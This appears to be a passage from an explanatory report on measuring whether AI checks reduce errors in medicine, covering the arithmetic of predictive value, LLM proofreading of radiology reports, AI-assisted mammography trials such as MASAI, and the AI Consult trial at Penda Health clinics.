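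People who give yes-or-no verdicts produce a single point on the plot instead of a curve, so a study that compares them with and without a machine has two points. If the point with the machine is higher and no further to the right, discrimination has improved. This happened in the Danish double reading described earlier, which found more cancers without adding false alarms. If the point is also further to the right, the study can't show whether discrimination improved or the participants just became readier to flag items, unless they also rated how suspicious they were of each item.

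### The arithmetic of rare errors

In the lenient row the program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which sounds respectable. But it raises 90 true flags and 990 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 90 out of 1,080, or 8%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × error rate) / [sensitivity × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)]

When errors are rare, the false alarm rate has the largest effect on the result of this formula because it applies to nearly every item. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the positive predictive value only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would increase it from 8% to 48%.

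The error rate of the test set matters just as much. If half the reports in a trial contain an error, as is common when researchers plant them, the same program has a positive predictive value of 90%, meaning that nine in ten of its flags are right. A buyer who expects the same on the ward will find that only one flag in twelve is right.

### Language models as proofreaders of radiology reports

Researchers have seen this with language models that proofread radiology reports. Some errors in these reports can be found from the text alone. For example, one report described a calcified vessel on the right side of a newborn's brain but placed it on the left in the conclusion.

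*Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on reports with planted errors. GPT-4 found 89% of the factual errors, while human readers found 33% to 69%. The researchers then ran it on 10,000 real head-scan reports that physicians had considered free of errors. It found 96 real errors, but only 5% of its flags were correct (its positive predictive value). Later papers quote 6%, or about 15 false alarms for each real error.

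Rewording the instructions could shift GPT-4's balance between sensitivity and specificity without improving its overall performance. One prompt was more sensitive and another more specific, but they had the same F1 score, a kind of average of sensitivity and positive predictive value. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to separate the search for errors from the decision about whether they are real. In its three-step method, a small, cheap model strips out headers and other clutter, OpenAI's o3 lists possible errors, and o3 then re-examines each candidate in a separate prompt, with instructions to keep only errors so clear that all trained radiologists would agree on them.

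They compared the method with simpler designs on 1,000 real reports:

| Design | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| Strip clutter, then one prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| Strip clutter, list candidates, re-examine | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The extra steps removed false alarms such as a supposed contradiction between "no masses" in the pelvis and tumours in the pelvic bones. Nobody reviewed the unflagged reports, so the sensitivity of each design is unknown. But according to the published version, *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the errors found by each design were a subset of those found by the next. The three-step method therefore found every error the single prompt had found, with 105 fewer false alarms, which means it was better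 at telling real errors from false alarms rather than just applying a stricter threshold. The gain depended on the model, since the positive predictive value fell back to 8.1% when a smaller one, o4-mini, replaced o3.

False alarms also account for most of the cost. Computing cost $9.72 per 1,000 reports for the single prompt and $5.57 for the three-step method. Reviewing the flags would cost about $905 and $417, respectively, at the paper's assumed pay for an American radiologist and one minute per flag.

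A re-examination step seems to help with other tools too. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a commercial program that checks reports for left-right mix-ups. Only 36% of the 898 reports it flagged contained one. A generative AI prototype that judged the same reports classified 97% of them correctly from the text alone and 98% when it could also consult the images.

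Two studies report much higher positive predictive values on real reports. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 800 emergency reports that apparently no senior doctor had yet reviewed. The model flagged 207 reports, and 117 of those contained true errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two senior radiologists labeled 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, and Alibaba's Qwen3 achieved 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity against their labels.

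| Study and model | Reports with a confirmed error | Positive predictive value | False alarms per 100 correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 | 1% | 5% | 15 to 18 |
| Kim and colleagues, o3 in three steps | 1.4% | 16% | 7.5 |
| Shen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 57% | 13 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 | 4.6% | 90% | 0.5 |

The last column, calculated from the published figures, changes the ranking. DeepSeek-R1 raised false alarms nearly as often as GPT-4. Its flags were right ten times as often mainly because errors were so common in those emergency reports. Qwen3's result is a real advance, and its positive predictive value would still be about 65% at an error rate of 1%.

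Part of that advance may come from how each study defined an error. Wang and colleagues counted typing mistakes, misnumbered conclusions and ambiguous punctuation as errors, whereas the three-step study counted typing mistakes as false alarms. A hospital mainly concerned with clean text would score the same flag differently from one mainly concerned with patient safety. The Kunming labels are also less certain than a sensitivity of 99% might lead a reader to think. Before they conferred, the two radiologists had 79% agreement on which reports were wrong, lower than Qwen3's later agreement with their joint verdict (94% on the equivalent measure).

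### Which errors remain

A proofreader can catch most errors and still leave a higher proportion of serious ones among those that remain. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, planted one of four kinds of error in each of 1,024 reports. GPT-4.1 detected 72% to 85% of the inappropriate recommendations, depending on the type of scan, but only 34% to 48% of the physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. In MRI reports, it detected 49% of the errors that put a finding in the wrong place, which could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

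The four kinds of error were equally common in the MRI reports before the check, so misplaced and impossible findings made up half of the errors. If someone had corrected every error GPT-4.1 noticed, these two kinds would have made up 71% of those that remained. The test could not measure false alarms, because every report in it was faulty and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Newer models may do better, especially if they can reason before they answer.

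Researchers' choice of which errors to include in a test can change how severe the tested errors are. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started with 4,480 reports that doctors at one hospital had amended. It excluded reports with a revised misdiagnosis, those whose errors could be confirmed only from the images, and controversial cases, which left 1,363 reports. DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors in the main test set, and did about as well on clinically significant errors as on minor ones. This is reassuring, but only about errors detectable from the text. A report that describes healthy lungs clearly and consistently will pass any text check, even if the X-ray shows a tumour.

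In the same study, an experienced radiologist judged 95% of DeepSeek-R1's suggested corrections accurate, and 91% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a hospital accepted every suggestion, five to nine of every 100 corrections would leave the report wrong, some by replacing the old error with a new one. The hospital would miss these errors if it counted every accepted correction as a success.

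The clearest case of a severity shift in a randomised trial comes from colonoscopy. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared examinations with and without detection software in 1,356 patients in Taiwan. Doctors found 1.41 adenomas per patient with the software and 1.20 without it. Three quarters of the increase came from growths of 5 millimetres or less. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.26 per patient with the software and 0.24 without), though the data are also consistent with a small benefit or harm. One drawback was that 10.4% of patients examined with the software qualified for a follow-up colonoscopy within three to five years, compared with 7.2% of those examined without it.

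Pooled trials show the same pattern, but more weakly. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the share of patients with at least one adenoma detected rose from 36.7% to 44.7%, and the share with advanced growths from 11.5% to 12.7%. Doctors value a high adenoma detection rate because patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop cancer later. That link may not hold if the extra adenomas are tiny.

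Professional bodies have taken different positions on this evidence. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* gives its top grade to the statement that such software improves adenoma detection. The American Gastroenterological Association neither recommends nor discourages routine use, because the long-term benefit is uncertain. Both can be right, because detecting more adenomas does not necessarily lead to fewer cancers.

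### Weighing one kind of error against another

To decide whether a mixed result is an improvement, someone has to say how bad each kind of error is. A change is worth making when

errors avoided × cost of each > added false alarms × cost of each + introduced errors × cost of each

Suppose a false alarm costs one unit, and a missed error and an introduced error each cost r units. The two sides are equal when r × avoided = false alarms + r × introduced, so the break-even ratio is

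r = added false alarms / (errors avoided − introduced errors)

For the checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, r is 990/90 = 11 if people correct every true flag and never spoil a correct report. The check is then worthwhile for anyone who thinks a missed error is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. If people instead correct 80% of the true flags and spoil correct work after 4% of the false alarms, as in the first worked example, they remove 72 errors and introduce 40. The net reduction is 32 errors, and r rises to 31. If they introduced as many errors as they removed, the check would not be worthwhile however bad a missed error was. In the Hungarian screening programme, which found 11 extra cancers with 37 needless call-backs, the ratio was only about 3.4.

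Medical statisticians use a version of this rule called *net benefit*. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, begin by asking how likely a disease must be before a doctor would act. A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk of serious cancer, but not below, accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. The doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If p is this threshold probability and n is the number of items,

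net benefit = true flags/n − (false alarms/n) × p/(1 − p)

Net benefit is measured in true flags, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cases per 100 people with no false alarms. A decision curve plots net benefit for every reasonable value of the threshold probability p, alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one.

Reasonable people can differ widely about the threshold p. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that helps clinicians choose between extensive and limited surgery for ovarian tumours. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so some would accept 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated properly, while others would accept only 1.5.

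That much disagreement can reverse the conclusion. At a threshold of 5%, the checker with 990 false alarms has a net benefit equal to 38 errors found per 10,000 reports (90 − 990/19). At 10%, it has a net harm equal to 20 errors (90 − 990/9). If people correct every true flag and introduce no new errors, a check is better than no check whenever its positive predictive value exceeds the threshold. This checker's positive predictive value is about 8%, so it is better than no check at the 5% threshold but worse at 10%.

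The surgeons' thresholds would be far too strict for proofreading, where a false alarm wastes a minute rather than leading to an operation. If a missed error in a report wastes an hour on average, the ratio is 60, and even the lenient checker is worth using, as long as reviewers stay alert through eleven false alarms for every real error.

Such weights can be criticised as arbitrary. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* acknowledges that the profit from a true positive and the loss from a false one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. But any choice of when a program should raise a flag implies a weight, even if it is unstated. Accuracy treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, amounts to setting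 the threshold at the prevalence. If 1% of reports contain errors, this makes a missed error 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

Researchers can let readers weigh the errors themselves by publishing counts of missed errors, false alarms and introduced errors, split by type and severity. A patient who dreads another colonoscopy and a patient who lost a parent to bowel cancer could then reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the Taiwanese trial. Readers can't apply their own weights to a single score, such as accuracy or adenomas per patient, because its weights are already fixed.

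A change that reduces some types of error and increases none is an improvement however the errors are weighted. In the sample of 1,000 reports, the three-step proofreader improved on the single prompt in this way, because it caught every error the single prompt caught and raised fewer false alarms. It still raised about five false alarms for each error it found, so whether it is better than no proofreader depends on how much weight false alarms are given relative to missed errors.

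## Cancer screening: the most thoroughly tested machine check

Breast screening is one of the best places to test whether a machine check reduces errors, because programmes screen hundreds of thousands of women and record both cancers and needless call-backs. The human baseline is also demanding, because two radiologists read each mammogram as standard practice in more than 27 European countries, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023).

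Many missed cancers are also found later, and registries record those diagnosed between a normal result and the next screening round as interval cancers. That count does not depend on anyone's judgment of the mammogram. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers, so preventing them is likely to matter to patients.

Only some interval cancers were missed at screening. Ng and colleagues cite an estimate that 22% of later cancers are visible, in hindsight, on the earlier images. If that is right, a checker that caught all of these would prevent only about a fifth of interval cancers. They also cite rates from 0.7 to 4.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women in different programmes, which screen at different intervals. A fair comparison therefore needs two groups of women in the same programme.

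### Computer-aided detection

Radiologists had a machine checker long before modern AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any of them needs further tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

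Much of the early support for CAD came from test sets, in which researchers chose the mammograms and measured how many cancers the software marked. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that other radiologists had originally passed as normal, including 31 from women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it. But they also wanted to call back healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%, and the software had marked 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer.

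This looks like a threshold shift. If suspicion scores follow the bell-curve model from the previous section, both results lie on almost the same ROC curve, with an area under it of about 0.64. The radiologists found more cancers because they flagged more women, which they could have done without software.

Ordinary clinics had similar results. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American registries that links mammograms to cancer diagnoses, had data on seven clinics that installed CAD between 1998 and 2002. After installation, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. The clinics detected 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before. Researchers estimated in 2007 that CAD led to about 157 call-backs for each extra cancer found. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to tell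 a gain of that size from chance.

These results did not settle the matter. *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues, 2008) argued that CAD would become increasingly important if designers paid more attention to some neglected issues.

A British trial from the same year produced one of CAD's best results, although it tested a different use. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists. The trial randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to one method, the other or both, with 28 in every 30 assigned to both. In that group, two radiologists found 199 of the 227 cancers, and one radiologist with CAD found 198. The call-back rate was 3.9% with CAD and 3.4% with two radiologists.

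So CAD could replace a second radiologist with a modest increase in false alarms. The trial did not show what CAD added to a single radiologist, which was how most American clinics used it, or what it would add to two.

Lehman and colleagues studied American use of CAD by comparing 495,818 digital mammograms read with it and 129,807 read without it, from 66 clinics between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
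|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In situ cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The only increase was in *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain the result.

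Clinics that bought CAD might have had weaker radiologists to begin with, so Lehman and colleagues looked separately at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this is a subgroup finding, and the radiologists may have read different kinds of cases with and without CAD. But the result doesn't support the idea that weaker radiologists masked a benefit from CAD.

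The number of false marks helps explain why CAD did not live up to its early promise. On the most optimistic estimate, for every 1,000 women screened, CAD would mark one cancer that the radiologist would otherwise have missed and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to act on that one mark and dismiss the rest. Earlier research had also found that radiologists were less likely to report a visible, non-calcified lesion if CAD had left it unmarked. A test that only counts the cancers marked by the software can't detect this error of omission. By the time Lehman and colleagues published their results, CAD was costing more than $400 million a year.

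### Adding AI after two radiologists

Modern systems learn from large collections of mammograms and flag far fewer of them than older ones did. In the studies below, the software flagged roughly 6% to 11% of mammograms for human review. In most of these programmes, one or more people also took a second look before anyone called the woman back, a safeguard the American clinics usually lacked.

The largest of these studies is ScreenTrustCAD, which Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists who could see the AI's output discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back.

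Lehnen and colleagues used nearly the same procedure in Germany. In the Hungarian programme, Ng and colleagues had the software check mammograms only after two radiologists had read them. They ran it in an initial pilot, an extended pilot and then live use. Across the last two stages, the software helped find 24 more cancers and led to 70 more call-backs. These totals leave out the initial pilot because the extended pilot includes its mammograms.

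| | Women screened | Cases only the AI flagged | Extra cancers | Extra call-backs without cancer | Needless call-backs per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues, extended pilot | 9,112 | 1,024 | 13 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Ng and colleagues, live use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 11 | 37 | 3.4 |
| Dembrower and colleagues | 55,581 | 1,898 | 19 | 68 | 3.6 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 15,356 | 861 | 10 | 139 | 13.9 |

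In all three programmes, the machine flagged cancers that two radiologists had cleared. People reviewed between 79 and 108 flagged cases for each extra cancer found. That is far fewer than the about 1,270 extra readings per extra cancer when Danish programmes add a second radiologist, although a consensus meeting takes more than one person's time.

The number of needless call-backs varied much more, mainly because people responded differently to the flags. In Germany, the consensus panel called back 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. In Stockholm, the panel called back under 5% of such women, but 40% of those whom at least one radiologist had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that panel members gave the AI's flags less weight because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong.

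That scepticism spared many healthy women a call-back, but it may also have led to some cancers being missed. Of the women called back after only the AI had flagged them, 22% had cancer, compared with 15% of those called back after a radiologist's flag. The difference suggests that the meeting required stronger evidence when a flag came from the AI alone. A later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, also found that cancer was more common among called-back women flagged by the AI than among those flagged by a radiologist.

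In Hungary, the share of women called back who had cancer fell as the programme moved from pilot to routine use: 6 of 6 in the initial pilot, 13 of 22 in the extended pilot, and 11 of 48 in live use. Three radiologists gave an opinion on every flag in the extended pilot, whereas one radiologist decided alone in live use. Clinics in the pilots had also already told the women that their results were normal, which may have made reviewers reluctant to call them back on weak evidence. For either reason, a hospital that budgets on pilot results could get worse results in routine use.

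Ng and colleagues calculated that, at a stricter preset threshold, the software would have flagged 457 cases in live use instead of 1,186 and led to 24 extra call-backs instead of 48. The programme would still have found 10 of the 11 extra cancers, and needless call-backs would have fallen from 3.4 to 1.4 per extra cancer. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which makes the software, so an independent programme should test the threshold before relying on it.

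### Which cancers the machine adds

Lehnen and colleagues recorded each tumour's type, which shows how the AI's errors differed from the radiologists'. Of the ten cancers that only the AI found, one was in situ and nine were luminal A-like, a hormone-sensitive type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that at least one radiologist had flagged. Four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target.

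| Type of cancer | Found by the AI | Found by an average radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Luminal A-like | 53 of 59 | 40 of 59 |
| Other invasive types | 35 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Triple-negative (included in the row above) | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

A possible reason is that slow-growing tumours more often distort the surrounding tissue, and the software was particularly good at recognising distortions. Three of the triple-negative tumours it missed appeared only as dense patches.

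If this pattern is real, adding the machine to two radiologists is useful, but replacing one of them with it is riskier, because the cancers it tends to miss are among the most dangerous. But a difference of two triple-negative tumours out of 12 could easily be chance. In ScreenTrustCAD, Dembrower and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of cancer that the AI and the radiologists detected. Five of the 19 extra cancers in that study were invasive tumours that were larger than two centimetres or had spread to the lymph nodes, so the extra cancers were not all minor.

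None of these studies can show whether an added check reduces interval cancers. Every woman in ScreenTrustCAD had her mammogram read by two radiologists and the AI, so the study has no group screened by radiologists alone with which to compare later cancers. Lehnen and colleagues used the same kind of design and also had too little follow-up to identify later cancers.

With no separate group for comparison, these studies also could not show whether the AI made radiologists less careful. The radiologists in Stockholm and Germany did not see the AI's verdict before giving their own, but they knew it would check the same images. If that made them less careful, the results for "two radiologists" would be worse than in a programme without AI, and the AI would look better than it is. The Hungarian figures are somewhat reassuring. Two radiologists found 14.9 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in live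 use, slightly more than the 13.8 they found in the extended pilot. But the two periods involved different women, so a small loss of care could still have gone unnoticed.

Simulations on old mammograms avoid this problem but can understate the benefit of adding AI. Sharma and colleagues took 275,900 past screens and replaced the second radiologist's verdict with the AI's. On the British mammograms, sensitivity fell slightly, from 86.1% to 83.9%. In ScreenTrustCAD, by contrast, one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The way the simulation settled disagreements may be part of the explanation. When the AI flagged a mammogram that both radiologists had passed, the simulation used the second radiologist's verdict, so it could not credit the AI with finding cancers that both had missed, which is the main reason to add it.

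### The MASAI trial

To find out whether AI reduces interval cancers, researchers have to assign women to separate groups and wait. A team in Sweden did this in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) and published the final results in January 2026 (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*).

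The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software from ScreenPoint Medical gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists could see the scores and the software's marks on suspicious areas. The researchers counted interval cancers over two years.

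| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, which many reports described as a 12% reduction. Lund University, which ran the trial, put "Fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement.

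The trial did not establish that reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The two groups differed by only 11 cancers among nearly 106,000 women. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about four trials out of ten.

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening, which statisticians call non-inferiority. Under their protocol, the AI method would pass if the confidence interval ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of the standard method, or about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% above the standard rate, so the AI method passed narrowly. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive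 AI May Have an Impact*, quotes the researchers' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

Interval cancers are so rare that even 106,000 women are too few to reliably detect a true reduction of 12%. At the Swedish rates, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

MASAI also did not test an added check on its own, because the researchers changed two things at once. They gave radiologists the software's scores and marks, which could help them find more cancers. They also removed the second radiologist for most women, which could lead to fewer cancers being found. The number of readings fell by 44%. Having two radiologists use the same software for every woman might work better than what the AI group did, or it might only add work. A third group screened this way would have helped to separate the two effects.

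For a programme that is short of radiologists, though, MASAI made the right comparison, because such a programme needs to know whether it can save nearly half of the readings without missing more cancers. The trial gives good evidence that it can, at least in similar conditions. The researchers used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one round of screening, all in Sweden. Kristina Lång, who led the study, says many Swedish regions have already started to introduce the method.

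### Overdiagnosis

The AI group's higher sensitivity, 80.5% against 73.8%, is harder to put down to chance (p = 0.031), but it doesn't prove that the group had fewer missed cancers. Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise without any fall in interval cancers.

The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 338/(338 + 93), or about 78%. More than two thirds of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest comes from having fewer interval cancers.

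Finding more cancers is good only if they would have done harm. *Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms during the woman's life. She may have surgery, radiotherapy or years of drugs for it without benefit. A biopsy cannot show which cancers these are, so every study of accuracy counts them as correct detections.

Random assignment should have given the two MASAI groups about the same number of tumours, but doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group, at screening or in the next two years, and about 355 in the standard group. Most of the 65 or so extra cancers presumably have undiagnosed counterparts in the standard group. Some of these counterparts will be found at the next screening round or later, which means AI brought the diagnosis forward, and the rest will never be found, which means AI caused an overdiagnosis. Researchers could estimate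 the split by following both groups for longer to see how far the standard group catches up.

Early evidence suggests that many of the extra cancers were clinically important. According to Lund University, most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. CAD, by contrast, had mainly increased detection of in situ cancers, which are more likely to be harmless.

The interval cancers offer a more direct test. An overdiagnosed tumour would never have become an interval cancer, so a programme that found only more of those would have just as many interval cancers as before. The AI group had fewer of the kinds that doctors worry about most:

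| Interval cancers | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Larger than two centimetres or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Invasive and not luminal A | 43 | 59 |

This is the best reply to the worry about overdiagnosis, but the numbers are small. Even the largest difference, 43 against 59, would arise by chance in about one trial in nine if the methods were equally good. A single tumour can also belong to all three rows, so the rows are not independent evidence. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive.

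Screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, which then had 14 fewer invasive interval cancers within two years. Even at face value, that reduction accounts for only about one in five of the extra detections. The rest could be cancers that the standard programme would have found two years later, perhaps at a stage that is harder to treat, or cancers that would have been better left undetected.

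### Trials from late 2026

In the studies so far, a flag led people to look again at the same mammogram. ScreenTrustMRI, a trial published in *The Lancet* in December 2026, used the flag to order a better test. Software picked out women who seemed to be at high risk even though radiologists had passed their mammograms as normal, and some of them then had an MRI scan. Their rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among high-risk women who had no scan, as Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*.

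MRI finds more tumours than mammography but is too expensive to offer to everyone, so AI was used to choose a small group for it (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). Adding MRI avoids one cause of shared errors because it provides information that the mammogram lacks. But the software had selected all the women in this comparison, so the result shows the value of MRI for such women, not that AI selects them better than other methods would, such as choosing women with dense breasts.

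England has begun EDITH, a much larger trial of AI in reading mammograms. The trial will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment had started by early December.

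EDITH could narrow the uncertainty that MASAI left. British women are screened every three years, so more cancers appear between screens, about 2.3 per 1,000 women in the British data that Sharma and colleagues collected for 2015. If the researchers count these interval cancers and divide 700,000 women equally between screening with and without AI, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true 14% reduction. They could still miss a true reduction of 12%, the best estimate from MASAI.

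## Consultations and prescriptions: better decisions without proven better outcomes

A cancer registry eventually shows which women a screening programme missed. A clinician who sees a child with a fever seldom gets such a clear answer, because most patients get better and don't come back. Studies of AI checks in ordinary clinics therefore tend to count *decision errors*, which are diagnoses or treatments that reviewers of the record judge to be wrong. Decision errors can become rarer without any visible reduction in harm to patients, for four reasons:

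- Most errors are harmless. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, cite an estimate that about 1% of medication errors lead to harm.
- Many illnesses clear up whatever the treatment. A child with a cold recovers with or without a needless antibiotic.
- Reviewers judge what the clinician wrote down, so a tool that prompts fuller notes can make the same care look better.
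- Serious harm is rare, and a study may include too few cases to show a real reduction.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in Nairobi that shows how a study of patient outcomes can miss an error. Clinician Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Software that checks her notes prompted her to examine his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the boy would have gone home and his cold would probably have cleared up, so a study that followed him for two weeks might have counted the visit as a success.

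### AI Consult at Penda Health

The software, AI Consult, is part of the electronic medical record at Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most patients. Each time an officer finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, OpenAI's model GPT-4o checks the record and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow comes with optional advice, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but may disregard.

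*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the other half, the software only logged the alerts they would have seen. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

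| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, main period | 95% confidence interval | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% | 17% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 6% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 4% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 50%. But when Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 4.3% of those seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and six in ten patients had no follow-up answer. Among those who answered, most treatment errors evidently did not stop people from feeling better.

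Patients' own reports are also an imperfect measure of treatment quality. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there. The raters did not know which group a visit belonged to, which limits how far they could have favoured the tool.

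The physicians rating the visits often disagreed, however. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement can hide a difference between the groups but is unlikely to create one. A shared preference for fuller notes is a bigger problem, because it could make the group with fuller notes look better even if both groups treated patients equally well.

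There are some signs of this. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, although part of that gap existed at the start. History-taking errors fell the most, and they are the type that depends most on what the clinician writes down. Physicians who rated the visits found a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, found a 22% reduction. Korom and colleagues suggest that this difference may be because one language model was grading notes that clinicians had revised in response to feedback from another.

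Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it. As in the nursing trial, no group had the extra time without the extra checker, so any improvement could be partly due to the extra time.

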